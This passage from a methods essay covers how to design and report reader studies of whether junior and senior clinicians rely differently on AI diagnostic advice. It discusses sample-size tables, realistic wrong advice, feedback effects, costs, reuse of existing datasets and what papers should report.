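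| Baseline cases per reader | Reliability | Readers needed if seniors average 15 points higher | Readers needed if seniors average 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.32 | 570 | 130 |
| 60 | 0.48 | 400 | 110 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 330 | 100 |

Recruiting experience groups with overlapping baseline accuracy reduces the number of readers needed far more than lengthening the baseline test does. Cutting the accuracy gap between the groups from 15 points to 5 reduces that number by about 70%, while more than tripling the number of baseline cases always reduces it by less than half. A study with a 5-point gap and 60 baseline cases would need about 50 readers to detect a difference of 15 points instead of 10.

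These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that the researchers know the reliability and that the effect of accuracy is linear. A team planning a real study should simulate it by inventing readers with a known *w*<sub>S</sub>, generating their answers, fitting the model, and repeating this a thousand times to count how often it detects the effect. They should also run the simulation with *w*<sub>S</sub> set to zero to check that false positives stay near 5%.

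Jabbour and colleagues used simulations to choose their target of 250 participants. That was enough to detect a 10% fall in accuracy after wrong advice, but they considered it too few to compare groups of clinicians.

### Is planted wrong advice realistic?

*Augmentation or erosion?* objects that the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured how readers responded to what they believed was an AI's advice, not to a tool in use. The objection also applies to the rotated design. Real AI mistakes are not random. A program may miss faint tumours that doctors also miss, whereas a planted mistake on an obvious tumour may look absurd, and experienced readers may be quicker to dismiss it.

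Researchers could follow Jabbour and colleagues and use only the AI's real mistakes, comparing aided and unaided readings of the same cases. This is more realistic, but the results apply only to the kinds of case this AI gets wrong. A compromise is to run two versions of an AI and choose cases on which they disagree. Some readers would see the correct answer and others the wrong one. Both answers would be real AI outputs, and the researchers could still assign them at random.

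These methods don't work when the clinician's skill affects the AI's answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. Researchers can give everyone the same stored images, but they would then learn little about clinics where juniors' scans also produce worse advice.

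Readers might also learn to distrust the AI during the study, because a quarter of its advice is wrong, which may be more than they would meet at work. Seniors might learn this faster. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured such learning in 203 people who answered sets of 12 trivia questions and guessed how many a partner had got right. Without feedback, participants rated an AI partner 3.0 points above themselves and a human partner 0.8 above. With feedback after every set, they changed their ratings quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.

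Reader studies should therefore not tell readers after each case whether the AI was right. Clinicians rarely get such immediate feedback at work anyway. Researchers should give every reader the same information about the AI and ask how accurate they expect it to be. If senior clinicians expect lower accuracy, that may be part of what they have learned from experience, so researchers shouldn't adjust for this expectation in the main analysis.

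### Does asking for a first answer change reliance?

Committing to a diagnosis first may make readers less willing to change it, but Tejeda and colleagues found little sign of this. With their three AIs, people were right 57%, 62% and 68% of the time when the advice appeared with the photograph, and 56%, 61% and 65% when they answered before seeing it. Statistical tests gave no evidence of a difference.

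This is reassuring but not decisive. Only 20 to 25 participants used each AI with each method. They classified everyday objects, with no professional pride at stake, and learned the right answer after every photograph. A senior radiologist may find it harder to retract a written diagnosis in front of colleagues.

In the rotated design, researchers avoid the problem by showing the advice with the image and inferring what each reader would have said without the advice. If they want to observe directly how readers change their answers, they can add a short third session in which readers answer before seeing the advice. Because this session comes last, it cannot influence the main results.

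### Paying for it

If a chest X-ray takes a minute and a half to read, each reader would need four hours for the 160 cases. Jabbour and colleagues paid each clinician $50 for about 20 minutes. At that rate, paying 110 readers would cost about $66,000. The study would also require work to prepare the cases and recruit from several hospitals.

A study can give each reader only some of the cases. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) describes several such designs, including one that assigns readers to random batches of cases and another that gives every reader the same workload. Researchers should keep some cases in common so that they can measure all readers' ability on the same scale. If they need a smaller study, they should reduce the number of cases per reader before reducing the number of readers.

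*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) instead divided at least 640 cases among four readers to save them time, so no two readers saw the same case. This can be an efficient way to judge image quality, but four readers are too few to show how experience affects reliance.

### What existing data can still show

The chest X-ray data that Yu and colleagues and Martin analysed are the best place to start. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reused them to study how advice changes beliefs and found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Researchers with both the readings and the survey answers on experience could fit the joint model. The AI's mistakes weren't random, but other radiologists read the same cases unaided, so the model can estimate how hard each case was. Large mistakes were rare, so the estimate of *w*<sub>S</sub> would be imprecise.

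Large screening trials may have too few readers to separate experience from accuracy. *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012) examined a trial of computer-aided detection with 28,204 cases. The data include each reader's training and years of experience, but there were only 27 readers.

Some experiments include too few unaided decisions to measure each clinician's baseline accuracy. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians saw AI advice on all but one of their four to six cases. Without advice, they chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). The 225 decisions could still be pooled to give one baseline for juniors and another for seniors.

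Researchers can also partly make up for a missing baseline. New radiologists with the same levels of experience could read the mammograms from the Dratsch experiment without any advice, which would show how many of the 12 crucial cases each group would normally get right. Researchers could then tell how much of the gap between the groups was there without AI. They still couldn't tell whether equally accurate juniors and seniors respond to AI advice in the same way, because they wouldn't know how accurate each of the original 27 radiologists was without it.

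### What to report

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found that studies measured clinicians' performance with AI much more often than whether they agreed with its advice or trusted it. Only five studies measured all three. The thyroid review recommends recording the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. For a study of experience, a paper should report:

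- which effect of experience it estimates, and whether seniority means years, title, training or caseload
- the number of readers at each level, with a plot of their unaided accuracy that shows how far the levels overlap
- the number of baseline cases, and the reliability of the baseline within each level as well as overall
- where the wrong advice came from, how often it appeared, how the researchers assigned it to cases, and what they told readers about the AI
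- each reader's right and wrong answers with correct, wrong and no advice, separately for diseased and healthy cases
- the difference in the effect of wrong advice between juniors and seniors, with its interval, before and after adjustment for ability
- the same difference for correct advice
- which of these analyses the researchers registered in advance.

Journals should also ask for an anonymised file with one row for each pair of reader and case, and columns for the advice, the correct answer, the reader's answer and the reader's seniority. Other researchers could then fit the joint model themselves or combine the readers from several small studies.
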